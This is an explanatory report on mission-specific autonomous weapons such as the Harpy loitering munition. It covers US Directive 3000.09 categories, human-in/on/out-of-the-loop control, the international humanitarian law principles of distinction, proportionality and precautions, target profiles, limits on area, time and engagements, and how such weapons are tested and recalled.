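# Autonomous weapons with a fixed mission: how they are specified, controlled and recalled

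## What is a mission-specific autonomous weapon?

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. An engagement is one use of force against one target. A mission-specific autonomous weapon does only one kind of job. Its designers and users decide beforehand what counts as a target, and it cannot switch to another task when circumstances change. Its target profile is the set of sensed features that it treats as marking a target. The mission parameters are the target profile and the other limits that people set before or during use (area, duration, number of engagements, conditions of use).

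Such weapons need not use much AI. Software trained on example images can help a drone pick out a tank in a camera image, but ordinary programmed rules are enough to recognise a radar signal, and a landmine needs no software. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) count landmines, missile interceptors and radar-homing missiles as autonomous weapons under the usual broad definition, and all of these have existed for decades. They also think the definition is too broad as it stands because, read literally, it covers an army's assault dogs.

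Some governments have preferred a much narrower definition. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent, which let it declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry wrote the definition so that it could say this. The broader definition has since become more widely accepted, and the wording that a UN expert group agreed in 2026 largely follows it. In a 2019 report featured in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross wrote that no clear technical line separates "automated" from "autonomous" systems.

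### One weapon, from launch to strike

The Harpy, from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target or runs out of time. It attacks air-defence radars, which are difficult targets because the crew of a mobile missile battery can keep the radar off, switch it on briefly to shoot, and switch it off again. A fairly cheap drone already overhead can strike while the radar is on.

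A commander decides which region's air defences to attack, and specialists load a library of radar signals that the weapon should treat as hostile. Nobody needs to know where the radars are, or even whether there are any. IAI advertises that crews can launch the Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location". The crew makes the last human decision when it fires the weapon from a canister on land or on a ship.

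The rest of the sequence appears in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Harpy loiters over the region for up to nine hours while its receiver waits for radio emissions. Software compares each emission with the library. When one matches, the weapon homes in on the source and attacks it. (Palladyne AI, a vendor of the weapon, gives nine hours as the length of the whole mission. That presumably includes the flight out, so the time over the target area may be shorter.)

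IAI's sales brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025) describes the weapon as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget". A person authorises an attack on any radar of a listed type in a given region during a given period, but no person picks the individual radar. A match shows only that a radar of that type is transmitting. The seeker senses radio emissions, so it can't detect who or what is next to the antenna.

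IAI also sells the Harop, a close relative of the Harpy that carries a camera and an infrared seeker. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) describes a remote operator who supervises the mission and can abort it, that is, command the weapon to cancel an engagement already under way. The Harpy brochure lists no such function.

### The American categories

The US Department of Defense has had a formal vocabulary for these differences since 2012, and most later writing either borrows it or argues with it. The current definitions come from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023):

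- A semi-autonomous weapon should, after activation, engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still do a great deal by itself, such as tracking, ranking the selected targets, timing the shot and steering itself in.
- An autonomous weapon can, after activation, select and engage targets with no further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

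The classification depends heavily on the meaning of "specific target group". The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. The Harpy's library is a list of radar types, so the Harpy counts as autonomous however short the list is.

The same glossary defines an unintended engagement as a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The definition includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

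A weapon's category determines what review it needs. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The directive does not cover mines. As of 2022, according to CSIS, no part of the department had tried to take a weapon through the review.

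None of this amounts to a ban, according to both War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, nevertheless reads the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Tan knows of no contrary report and no official confirmation. That reading seems a little stronger than the directive's text, which requires signatures but does not rule anything out.

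The definitions may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026, until early September, to update the directive, and ordered a yearly review after that. Lundgren and Wood still quoted the 2023 definition in a draft dated 3 November.

### In, on and out of the loop

People also use older, looser terms alongside the official ones. A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each engagement, and a human on the loop if a person watches and can veto engagements. The human is out of the loop if the weapon needs no approval and nobody can veto its engagements. These terms roughly correspond to semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised autonomous weapons and other autonomous weapons, respectively.

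A weapon's level of autonomy and the human's place in the loop match only roughly, which can cause confusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) treats "semi-autonomous" and "human in the loop" as the same thing, and includes fire-and-forget missiles, which a person aims but may be unable to influence after launch. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human *on* the loop, which the Pentagon would class as autonomous. The entry rightly notes that the line between "on" and "out of" the loop can be thin. A commander can switch a sentry gun off, but while it is on, it selects targets and fires by itself. The entry puts the US Navy's Phalanx, a ship's last-ditch defence against missiles, and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence in the same position, because people may be watching but are far slower than the machine.

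US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can meet this standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Some American officials have misstated this policy. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told reporters that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). CSIS noted the same mistake by an army colonel and a four-star general in 2021.

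### Why the same weapon can change category

These labels describe a weapon in a particular use. IAI's Mini Harpy, a 50-kilogram drone, carries a radar-homing seeker and a camera, and IAI offers it with either "man in the loop" or fully autonomous operation. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises automatic search and engagement of moving and stationary targets. Yet Janes reported that, at the weapon's launch, IAI promised operators would have control up to the last moment and could call off the attack at any stage. The two claims presumably describe different modes, so the same drone could be semi-autonomous on one sortie and autonomous on the next.

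The same fire-and-forget missile can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how its crew uses it, without any mode switch. The Pentagon counts it as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that, when the seeker turns on, the only targets in view are the ones an operator selected. If the crew fires it at a stretch of sea where they expect enemy ships but have not selected a particular one, the seeker selects the target.

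A weapon's category can also become doubtful in mid-flight. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a specific target group at launch, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan thinks that letting the drones hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation would arguably break the chain of human judgement, and that it would be unclear how to hold the commander responsible if the swarm then broke the law. A supervised weapon raises a similar difficulty if it loses its radio link, because its supervisor can no longer veto what it does.

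The Pentagon categorizes weapons by their intended use. A weapon with both exempt and non-exempt modes needs the full senior review, and commanders need new approval to use an exempt weapon in a way its exemption does not cover.

### The main families and their current use

| Family | What it senses | How long it acts alone | Can someone call it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | Pressure, a tripwire, or a ship's magnetism and noise | Months to decades, unless a timer disarms it | Usually not; someone has to clear it |
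| Ship and air defence guns and missiles | Radar tracks of incoming objects | Seconds per engagement, though the automatic mode can stay on for much longer | An operator can switch the system off, but cannot take back a fired shell |
| Loitering munitions | Radar emissions, camera and infrared images, or both | At least 80 minutes' endurance for the Mini Harpy; up to nine hours for the Harpy | Depends on the model: Harop and Mini Harpy have an abort function |
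| Drones with automatic terminal guidance | A camera image of the target, often one that a pilot has marked | The last seconds or minutes of the flight | Usually, as long as the radio link holds |
| Swarms | Whatever the drones in the group sense and share | From moments to the whole flight, depending on the task | Only the drones that a command can still reach |

Mines and automatic air defences are ordinary military equipment. CSIS wrote in 2022 that dozens of militaries use autonomous missile defences, and that this is widely accepted. IAI says the Harpy is in service with several air forces, and claims in its 2025 sales brochure to have more than 40 years of operational experience with the weapon. The brochure gives no indication of how often the Harpy has been fired in combat.

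The newer families are in use in the war in Ukraine. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026) reports that drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides and also lay mines. Most of these drones are far from autonomous, though automatic target recognition and navigation aids are routine, partly because jamming so often cuts the link to the pilot. A typical strike has one pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensors, an engineer for the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage, so one small drone hitting one target takes three to six people. Drones of different types do attack together in coordinated packages, but with so many people involved, these are hardly swarms that find their own targets.

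It is less clear whether anyone has gone further. CSIS states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and that Russia has come closest with a model called the V2U. Later in the same paper, CSIS describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements could be true if the V2U selects targets by itself but still depends on people for other tasks, such as planning the route, though CSIS does not specify whether it does.

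The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that LAWS were "not yet in widespread development". That is hard to reconcile with the Harpy, and even harder with landmines, unless the statement covers only newer weapons that can distinguish many kinds of target. It may be about right for those, although funding is growing quickly. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and CSIS puts its fiscal year 2027 budget request at roughly $54 billion.

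### What the law asks of an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to any others. Three of its principles matter most here.

The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. An enemy air-defence radar is a lawful target, but a civilian airport's weather radar normally is not, so whether a Harpy attack complies with this rule depends heavily on which radar signals are in the weapon's library.

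Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Each attack must be judged separately, because a strike on a radar that might be proportionate in an empty field might be disproportionate if the same radar were beside a full hospital.

Under the rule of precautions in attack, those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to spare civilians. They must check that the target is military, and choose means and timing that keep incidental harm low.

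*Warfare* describes a continuing dispute over whether machines can, or ever will, draw these distinctions in context. With a mission-specific weapon, timing is often the more practical issue. The people who launch a Harpy must make judgements about civilians hours before the strike, for every place in the region where a listed radar might appear.

### Four meanings of "control"

People who argue about human control of weapons often mean different things by it. One is setting limits beforehand by choosing the target profile, the area and the duration. People set at least some of these limits for every weapon in the table, even if they only choose where to lay a mine. This is the only kind of control that IAI advertises for the Harpy.

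Approving means that a person authorizes a particular engagement before it happens. The Harop works this way. A fire-and-forget missile does too, in a sense, though the approval comes at launch and may be impossible to withdraw.

Supervising a weapon means watching it closely enough to notice when something goes wrong. Supervision requires a display that shows what the weapon is doing, a link that sends the information to the display, and a person with enough time to take it in. A Phalanx crew has the display and the link but very little time to take in what they show.

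Several commands besides the abort can stop a weapon. A recall ends the mission and brings the weapon back or sends it somewhere safe. Deactivation leaves it unable to engage. An override is broader and covers any human decision that replaces one made by the system. Some weapons can also stop without a supervisor or a radio, as when a timer disarms a mine. The Pentagon expects something comparable of all its autonomous weapons. If one cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

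## How is the weapon told what to attack, where and for how long?

A commander starts with a purpose, such as keeping an enemy tank battalion from reaching a bridge before morning. A mission-specific weapon can't work from a purpose, so before launch people have to translate it into features a sensor can measure and limits on where, when and how often the weapon may strike. A planner that took orders in ordinary language could do some of this itself. Each step of the translation loses information, so a weapon can follow its specification exactly and still hit something the commander never meant to attack.

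### From a purpose to a sensor reading

The commander and a legal adviser first decide what kinds of object the weapon may attack. Under the law of war, a military objective must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Enemy tanks normally meet both conditions. But "enemy tanks" covers more than the commander had in mind, because it includes tanks that have broken down or are driving away from the bridge. It also treats every tank as equally worth hitting, although destroying the last tank of a beaten battalion may offer far less advantage than destroying the first. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross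 (ICRC), the advantage of destroying identical objects changes with the wider military situation.

Engineers then replace the legal category with a target profile, which is a generalised pattern of sensor measurements. The sensors on these weapons measure properties such as heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound and radio emissions. A profile might be the outline and infrared signature of a type of tank, moving at a certain speed in a certain direction.

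None of these measurements shows who owns the tank. In Ukraine both armies use tanks of the same Soviet designs, and each has captured some from the other. The profile also fits a tank whose crew is trying to surrender. Likewise, if an army hands an air-defence radar over to civilian air traffic control, the radar's signal can stay the same while its legal status changes. The profile is a proxy for "military objective", so an object can match it without being a military objective, and the sensor cannot detect the difference.

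In the last step, software on board the weapon compares each sensor reading with the target profile and accepts or rejects it. Darkness, weather and decoys can cause errors in this comparison. The ICRC lists four conditions for the weapon to be reliable: the profile must fit the legal definition, the sensor must detect the features in the profile, the software must trigger correctly, and the strike must land on the selected object. Better engineering can improve the sensor, the software and the aim. It does much less to make the profile fit the law, because the facts missing from the profile, such as who owns the vehicle, what its crew intends or what happened an hour ago, often leave no trace that a sensor could measure.

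The book chapter *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) describes how using AI for targeting generally makes the law of targeting more mechanical and objective. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions contain fairly indeterminate terms, which have to be turned into determinate criteria before software can apply them. Engineers can test a fixed criterion, and the weapon will apply it the same way every time. But nobody exercises the judgement that the open wording calls for unless a person does so before launch.

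Target profiles of people leave out far more relevant information than profiles of equipment. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands, and another who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. The two movements could look much alike in sensor data. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a sign of a wish to negotiate. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base is legally protected from attack if the motive is personal gain, but not while stealing on behalf of the enemy, and a camera cannot detect the motive.

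The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Lundgren and Wood take no position on which weapons should be permissible, but they agree with part of the ICRC's reasoning because they think machines are generally more reliable at identifying vehicles and other equipment than at judging whether a person is a combatant.

### Limits on area, time and number

Because the profile is only a stand-in, commanders also restrict the circumstances in which they rely on it. The ICRC thinks the law requires this. It regards each engagement as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. At that moment, it says, the commander must be satisfied that any strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period, would be lawful. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. Whichever view is correct, a small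 area and a short mission leave the commander fewer possibilities to consider at launch.

According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles, radars, warships and similar objects, mostly in places where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many of these weapons are fixed in place. Armies have used mines with far less restraint.

A limit on a weapon can be built into the machine, such as software that blocks firing outside a set of coordinates, or it can be given in orders. An order to launch only at night over a closed road works only if people follow it. Tan notes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but are fielded as semi-autonomous by "doctrine and policy alone". A new order might be enough to change how such a weapon behaves.

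The main American rule, in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, is that a weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and within any other relevant environmental and operational constraints. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The rule also covers semi-autonomous weapons, and it is among the requirements that senior officials must verify before an autonomous weapon enters formal development. A weapon with no radio link can't get further input, so it can comply only by breaking off.

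The directive doesn't set a maximum area or time. A commander who intends a weapon to search 5,000 square kilometres for nine hours seems to satisfy the rule, as long as the weapon stays within what the commander intended.

### What the 2023 directive added

Paul Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, compared the current text with the 2012 version, whose drafting group he had led. The 2012 version required a time limit only. The area limit is new, as is the reference to other constraints, and Scharre concludes that the department can no longer field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". Several other changes also tie a weapon more closely to its specification:

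- An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the original approval.
- Reviewers must check that the weapon's design and planned use take account of risks to things that are not targets. Scharre calls this an important addition, since much of the worry about autonomous weapons is that they will hit the wrong thing.
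- The directive now defines "specific target group", the term that separates semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the document.

One change, however, loosened the requirements for testing and training, which used to have to "ensure" that weapons would behave as intended and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

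Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense, a defence news site, that the revision made the approval process clearer without imposing major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, which is compatible with Scharre's reading. The revision did add an area limit, but the commander's intentions set the size of the area, so the limit mainly rules out weapons for which nobody has set a boundary. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but as worded, the waiver leaves the general policy on time and area in force.

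Any of this could change in the rewrite that the White House ordered in June 2026. In a letter to the defence secretary that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) said the existing procedures ensure that weapons are "geographically delimited in use" and can be terminated. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement.

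### What each limit buys: a worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A commander draws a box of 50 square kilometres that holds 5 target vehicles and 200 civilian ones. A group of armed drones inspects every vehicle once and attacks each one that the recognition software classifies as a target. The software classifies 90 percent of the target vehicles and 1 percent of the civilian vehicles as targets.

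On average the drones make 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 right engagements and 200 × 0.01 = 2 wrong ones, so 31 percent of their engagements are wrong. The share is this high, even with a false-alarm rate of only 1 percent, because there are 40 civilian vehicles for every target. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect.

| Case | Right engagements | Wrong engagements | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original box | 4.5 | 2 | 31% |
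| The original box plus an equal area with 200 civilian vehicles and no targets | 4.5 | 4 | 47% |
| The original box, with a cap of one engagement | 0.69 | 0.31 | 31% |
| A 10 square km box with all 5 targets and 40 civilian vehicles | 4.5 | 0.4 | 8% |
| The original box after road closures, with 20 civilian vehicles left | 4.5 | 0.2 | 4% |
| The original box, if 20 of the 200 civilian vehicles are the same model as the targets | 4.5 | 19.8 | 81% |

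The area limit keeps the weapon away from places without targets, where any engagement would be a mistake. Doubling the area adds two wrong engagements and no right ones. If scouts can narrow the targets down to a fifth of the original area, the share of wrong engagements falls to 8 percent with the same software. This benefit depends on knowing where the targets are, because a smaller area in the wrong place would just contain fewer of them.

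If there is traffic, lengthening the mission has much the same effect as enlarging the area. If another 200 civilian vehicles drive into the box during a second hour and no new targets arrive, the total is the same as for the doubled area. The second hour alone is much worse than 47 percent, because the drones have already destroyed most of the targets and nearly everything left to accept is civilian. A longer mission also allows more time for a vehicle to change hands or a crew to give up.

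A cap on the number of engagements doesn't improve the odds that an attack hits the right target. If the drones must stop after one attack, the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle is about 31 percent, so the expected number of wrong engagements falls from 2 to about 0.31. The expected number of right engagements also falls, from 4.5 to about 0.69. The figure of 0.31 assumes that the drones come across vehicles at random and may look at the same one again. If they look at each vehicle only once, it is nearer 0.28.

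The cap limits the damage even if the software is far worse than anybody believed, and it lets people look at the result before they launch again. The limit applies per launch, so ten capped launches could still result in ten mistakes. The Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a precedent for a numerical cap. As the ICRC describes it, a weapon escapes that treaty's ban only if it has fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single object, along with other safeguards.

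Changing the conditions in which the weapon is used can reduce wrong engagements as much as improving its software. If closing the roads cuts the number of civilian vehicles from 200 to 20, it reduces wrong engagements as much as cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth.

The example makes the weapon look more accurate than it would be on a real battlefield. It assumes that mistakes fall at random across the civilian vehicles, whereas software tends to make the same mistake on all vehicles that look alike, as in the last row of the table. It also assumes that the commander knows both error rates and the number of vehicles. In practice, testers have to estimate the error rates, and their estimates may not hold in combat.

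On the ICRC's view, an attack using the original box would be unlawful. The ICRC writes that activating a weapon against, say, troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes, and the commander in the example expects two such strikes. The cap would probably not make the attack lawful, since a 31 percent chance is still easy to foresee.

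The US Department of Defense's directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean avoiding risk by never engaging. It gives no figure for "acceptable", but assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

### Military objectives by nature

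The ICRC proposes to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature. These include tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets, warships, military radars and missiles. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a hotel where troops are staying temporarily and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.

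Much of the case for the restriction is that some targets can stop being lawful between launch and strike. A warship that is a lawful target when a crew launches the weapon will very probably still be one when the weapon arrives. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), addressed to the negotiators who meet under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), contrasts this with a civilian bus. The bus becomes a lawful target when an army borrows it to move soldiers, but the army returns it to ordinary service before the strike, and its shape never changes.

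Objects that are military by nature are also easier to recognise. A profile based on the sonar signature and shape of a type of military submarine is unlikely to fit a merchant ship, but a profile of a utility truck that soldiers have taken over will also fit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The last row of the table shows this situation, in which 81 percent of engagements are wrong even though the recogniser works well. The law also presumes that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian when there is doubt, and a fixed profile cannot take that doubt into account.

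Drafts of the CCW negotiating text from May and December 2025 contained this restriction. The negotiators had dropped it by July 2026, and the ICRC asked them in August to put it back.

The restriction would still let an army attack the hill, the hotel and the bridge with weapons that are not autonomous, if the other legal conditions hold. The commander at the start of this section might well prefer to destroy the bridge and leave the tanks alone. That doesn't require an autonomous weapon, because a person can pick the bridge from a map and send an ordinary guided missile. Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon that only locks on to a target someone has already chosen is not autonomous.

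The restriction would hinder an army more where its targets move and look civilian. An army fighting insurgents who travel in pickup trucks would have few targets that are military by nature, and jamming could prevent its pilots from selecting the trucks one by one. Lawyers could also argue about whether bolting a heavy machine gun to a pickup makes it military by nature. The army would be unable to make some attacks on these trucks, but those are also the attacks for which a target profile works worst. On balance the ICRC's argument looks stronger than the reply, at least for weapons that recognise vehicles by shape.

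Even with this restriction, a target can match the proxy when attacking it would be unlawful. The ICRC claims only that the restriction lowers this risk. A tank is military by nature even when its crew is surrendering, and a strike on a military radar can still be disproportionate. The ICRC would therefore combine the restriction with limits on area, duration and scale, and would allow the weapons only where no civilians are present.

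### Building the law into the machine

If a profile leaves out the law, engineers could try to add it in software. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues described an "ethical governor", a component that checks what a robot is about to do against a set of constraints. According to Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Chavannes and colleagues suggested in 2020 that such a governor could keep autonomous weapons within IHL, but noted that several technical problems remained unsolved. Patell and Guest consider the biggest to be turning the constraints into signals that a machine can act on.

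A rule such as "do not fire on anyone who is surrendering" can be written in one line of code, but it has no effect unless another part of the system can detect surrender. The governor gets its information from the same sensors as the rest of the weapon, so it also lacks the facts missing from the target profile.

A governor that can only withhold fire still has some merit, because it will not cause additional attacks and can enforce rules whose inputs are measurable, such as a no-fire zone around a hospital at known coordinates. But it may withhold fire when it shouldn't, which would matter a great deal on a ship with a missile coming in.

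A more ambitious proposal is a weapon that can fire only in defence. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed such "active shields" in 1987. Defence has traditionally needed weapons that are also useful for attack, but Drexler thought that better technology might make purely defensive ones possible. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could use them to reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to overrun them. Preventing a first strike is a different problem from protecting civilians from a misdirected drone, but both require a machine to apply a rule about when force is allowed.

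Patell and Guest set demanding conditions. Rivals would need a way to verify that the weapon has the constraint and that nobody can remove it. Active shields would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal, because otherwise the country could attack with its other weapons. The weapon's test for whether its owner is under attack would have to withstand deception from both sides. The owner might fake an attack to unlock the weapon, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked. Each government would also have a reason to propose criteria that it secretly knew how to fool.

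Lundgren and Wood point out that it is hard to classify a weapon as offensive or defensive because that depends largely on how people use it. They suggest looking at whether it can move, since a gun fixed to a base will usually be defending the base. This is a useful rule of thumb, though it would be hard to apply to a fixed missile launcher with a long range.

Narrower constraints look more practical. Patell and Guest compare the defence-only rule with a geofence, a boundary that software enforces. Their example is an intercontinental missile that would disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, even if its target were within range. A geofence requires a machine to determine its own position, whereas a defence-only rule requires it to determine who attacked whom. An enemy can interfere with positioning too, for instance by faking satellite navigation signals, but it is a much smaller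 problem and engineers understand it far better.

Built-in constraints are most dependable for limits that are easy to state, such as area, time and number. For surrender, change of use and proportionality, someone still has to decide before launch whether the situation is simple enough for the profile to be safe. The ICRC adds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that a technical feature such as automatic self-deactivation does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions.

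### Learning during a mission

All of this assumes that the specification stays the same after launch. Many recognition systems learn from example images, but the specification can still be fixed if engineers finish the training, freeze the software and test the frozen version. If a weapon kept learning in flight, its target profile might come to differ from the one the commander approved.

In the worked example, a drift in the false-alarm rate from 1 to 3 percent would raise the number of wrong engagements from 2 to 6, or 57 percent of all engagements, and might go unnoticed. Learning could also compound errors. If the software treated each vehicle it had attacked as a confirmed example of a target, one strike on a civilian truck could make it more likely to classify the next one as a target.

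Lundgren and Wood argue that weapons that learn in real time almost certainly can't go through the testing that the law requires, because the weapon in use would no longer be the same as the one tested, and that fielding one would be illegal. They cite two rules in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The first is the duty to determine whether a new weapon's use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". The second is the ban on weapons that their users can't direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they can't limit.

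Similarly, the ICRC thinks that a weapon whose learning makes its effects unpredictable would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and that states must repeat the legal review whenever learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. It also worries that a complex swarm of drones may behave in ways its users can predict only as probabilities.

Lundgren and Wood object for the same reason to a 2022 definition by Taddeo and Blanchard, which says an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states and may also be able to change its own rules. They say the definition would make every autonomous weapon illegal. Their objection seems right about changing rules but too strong about internal states, because any homing missile changes its internal state when it goes from searching to tracking.

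The Department of Defense's directive distinguishes a system's current status, which it calls the "operating state", from its ability to pass from one operating state to another, which it calls the "state transition matrix". After a weapon's initial operational tests, further changes to the system require appropriate testing. A new operating state needs its own tests, and a change to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system. The directive doesn't mention learning during a mission, but it's hard to see how a weapon that rewrote its own rules in flight could meet these requirements.

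Militaries still have a reason to want weapons that learn, because enemies repaint their vehicles, build decoys and change their radar signals, and a frozen profile goes out of date. Under the directive, people update the software between missions instead. Before a weapon enters service, tests must show that people can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The retesting rules also apply to these updates, so the department has to choose between sending weapons out with an old profile and holding them back while it tests a new one.

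## How is it tested, and how is a faulty type withdrawn?

Whenever engineers change a weapon's software or target profile, testers have to test again whether it recognises its targets, rejects everything else, stays within its limits and stops when an operator tells it to. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 calls for evidence of this from "realistic operational environments", against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. These conditions are the hardest part of testing to arrange because the tests take place before the war.

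### What the tests have to show

Recognition tests measure how often the weapon accepts a real target and how often it accepts something else. In the worked example, these rates were 90 percent and 1 percent. A range with ten old tank hulls is fine for measuring the first rate but nearly useless for the second, which depends on how the software treats tractors, buses and fuel lorries, and few ranges have hundreds of those vehicles in motion.

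Testers check the weapon's limits by trying to make it exceed them, and it passes if it breaks off the attack. They can place a target the weapon would normally attack just outside the boundary, give the weapon a false position, or let the permitted time run out during an attack.

Stop commands need testing at every stage of the flight, and above all when something else has already gone wrong, because an operator is most likely to want an abort when the software is malfunctioning. The directive requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and an interface that gives operators transparent feedback on the system's status. The Harpy's brochure lists no abort function, so its testers could check only whether it stops by itself.

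The directive defines "failure" broadly, to include software errors, broken parts, operator mistakes, jamming, enemy decoys, tampering in the supply chain and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

There is some dispute about which failures matter most. The 2012 directive defined an unintended engagement by the damage the force caused, while the 2023 version refers to force used "against" unintended persons or objects. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, thinks the new wording could exclude harm to civilians who were never the target. A Pentagon official told the group that the change was meant to broaden the term. The worry seems overstated, since the new definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage. However, a test that counts only strikes on wrong targets would miss such damage.

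### From simulation to exercises

Testing usually starts in simulation, where engineers can run the recognition software on many computer-generated scenes, varying the light, weather and camera angle, without endangering anyone. Simulation is also the cheapest way to retest after a software update. Under the directive, testers must use automated tools whenever feasible to check that an update has not degraded critical safety features. But a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include, so simulated tests will not cover a tank with a tree on its roof unless someone modelled one.

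Engineers then test real hardware on a range against known targets and compare the results with the specification. In operational tests, ordinary troops use the weapon as they would in combat, ideally while another team jams it, hides from it and tries to trick it. Under the directive, testers should also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is hard to cover in a test plan written in advance.

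US practice lags behind this sequence in places. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, made 13 recommendations for the Pentagon's test policies. They included involving testers early, testing in repeated short rounds, and using digital twins (computer models that engineers keep matched to a real system). The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. As of August 2026 it had acted on none of the 13, according to a letter to the defence secretary published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

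### What a clean record proves

A weapon that passes 300 independent trials without a failure may still fail in use. One that fails on average once in every 200 uses has a 22 percent chance of passing all 300 trials.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this chance drops to 5 percent when p is just under 1 percent, so any weapon with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of getting through all 300 without a failure. This is what it means to say that the rate is below 1 percent "with 95 percent confidence". After n trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

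| Trials with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | about 1,400 |
| 300 | 1% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

Reducing the upper bound on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent, and testers would need roughly 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 percent.

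At an invented price of $50,000 each, 3,000 live rounds would cost $150 million. Testers can save a lot of money by carrying the seeker under an aircraft and having it identify vehicles without attacking them. This tests the recognition software many times, but it doesn't test the launch, the final dive or the abort.

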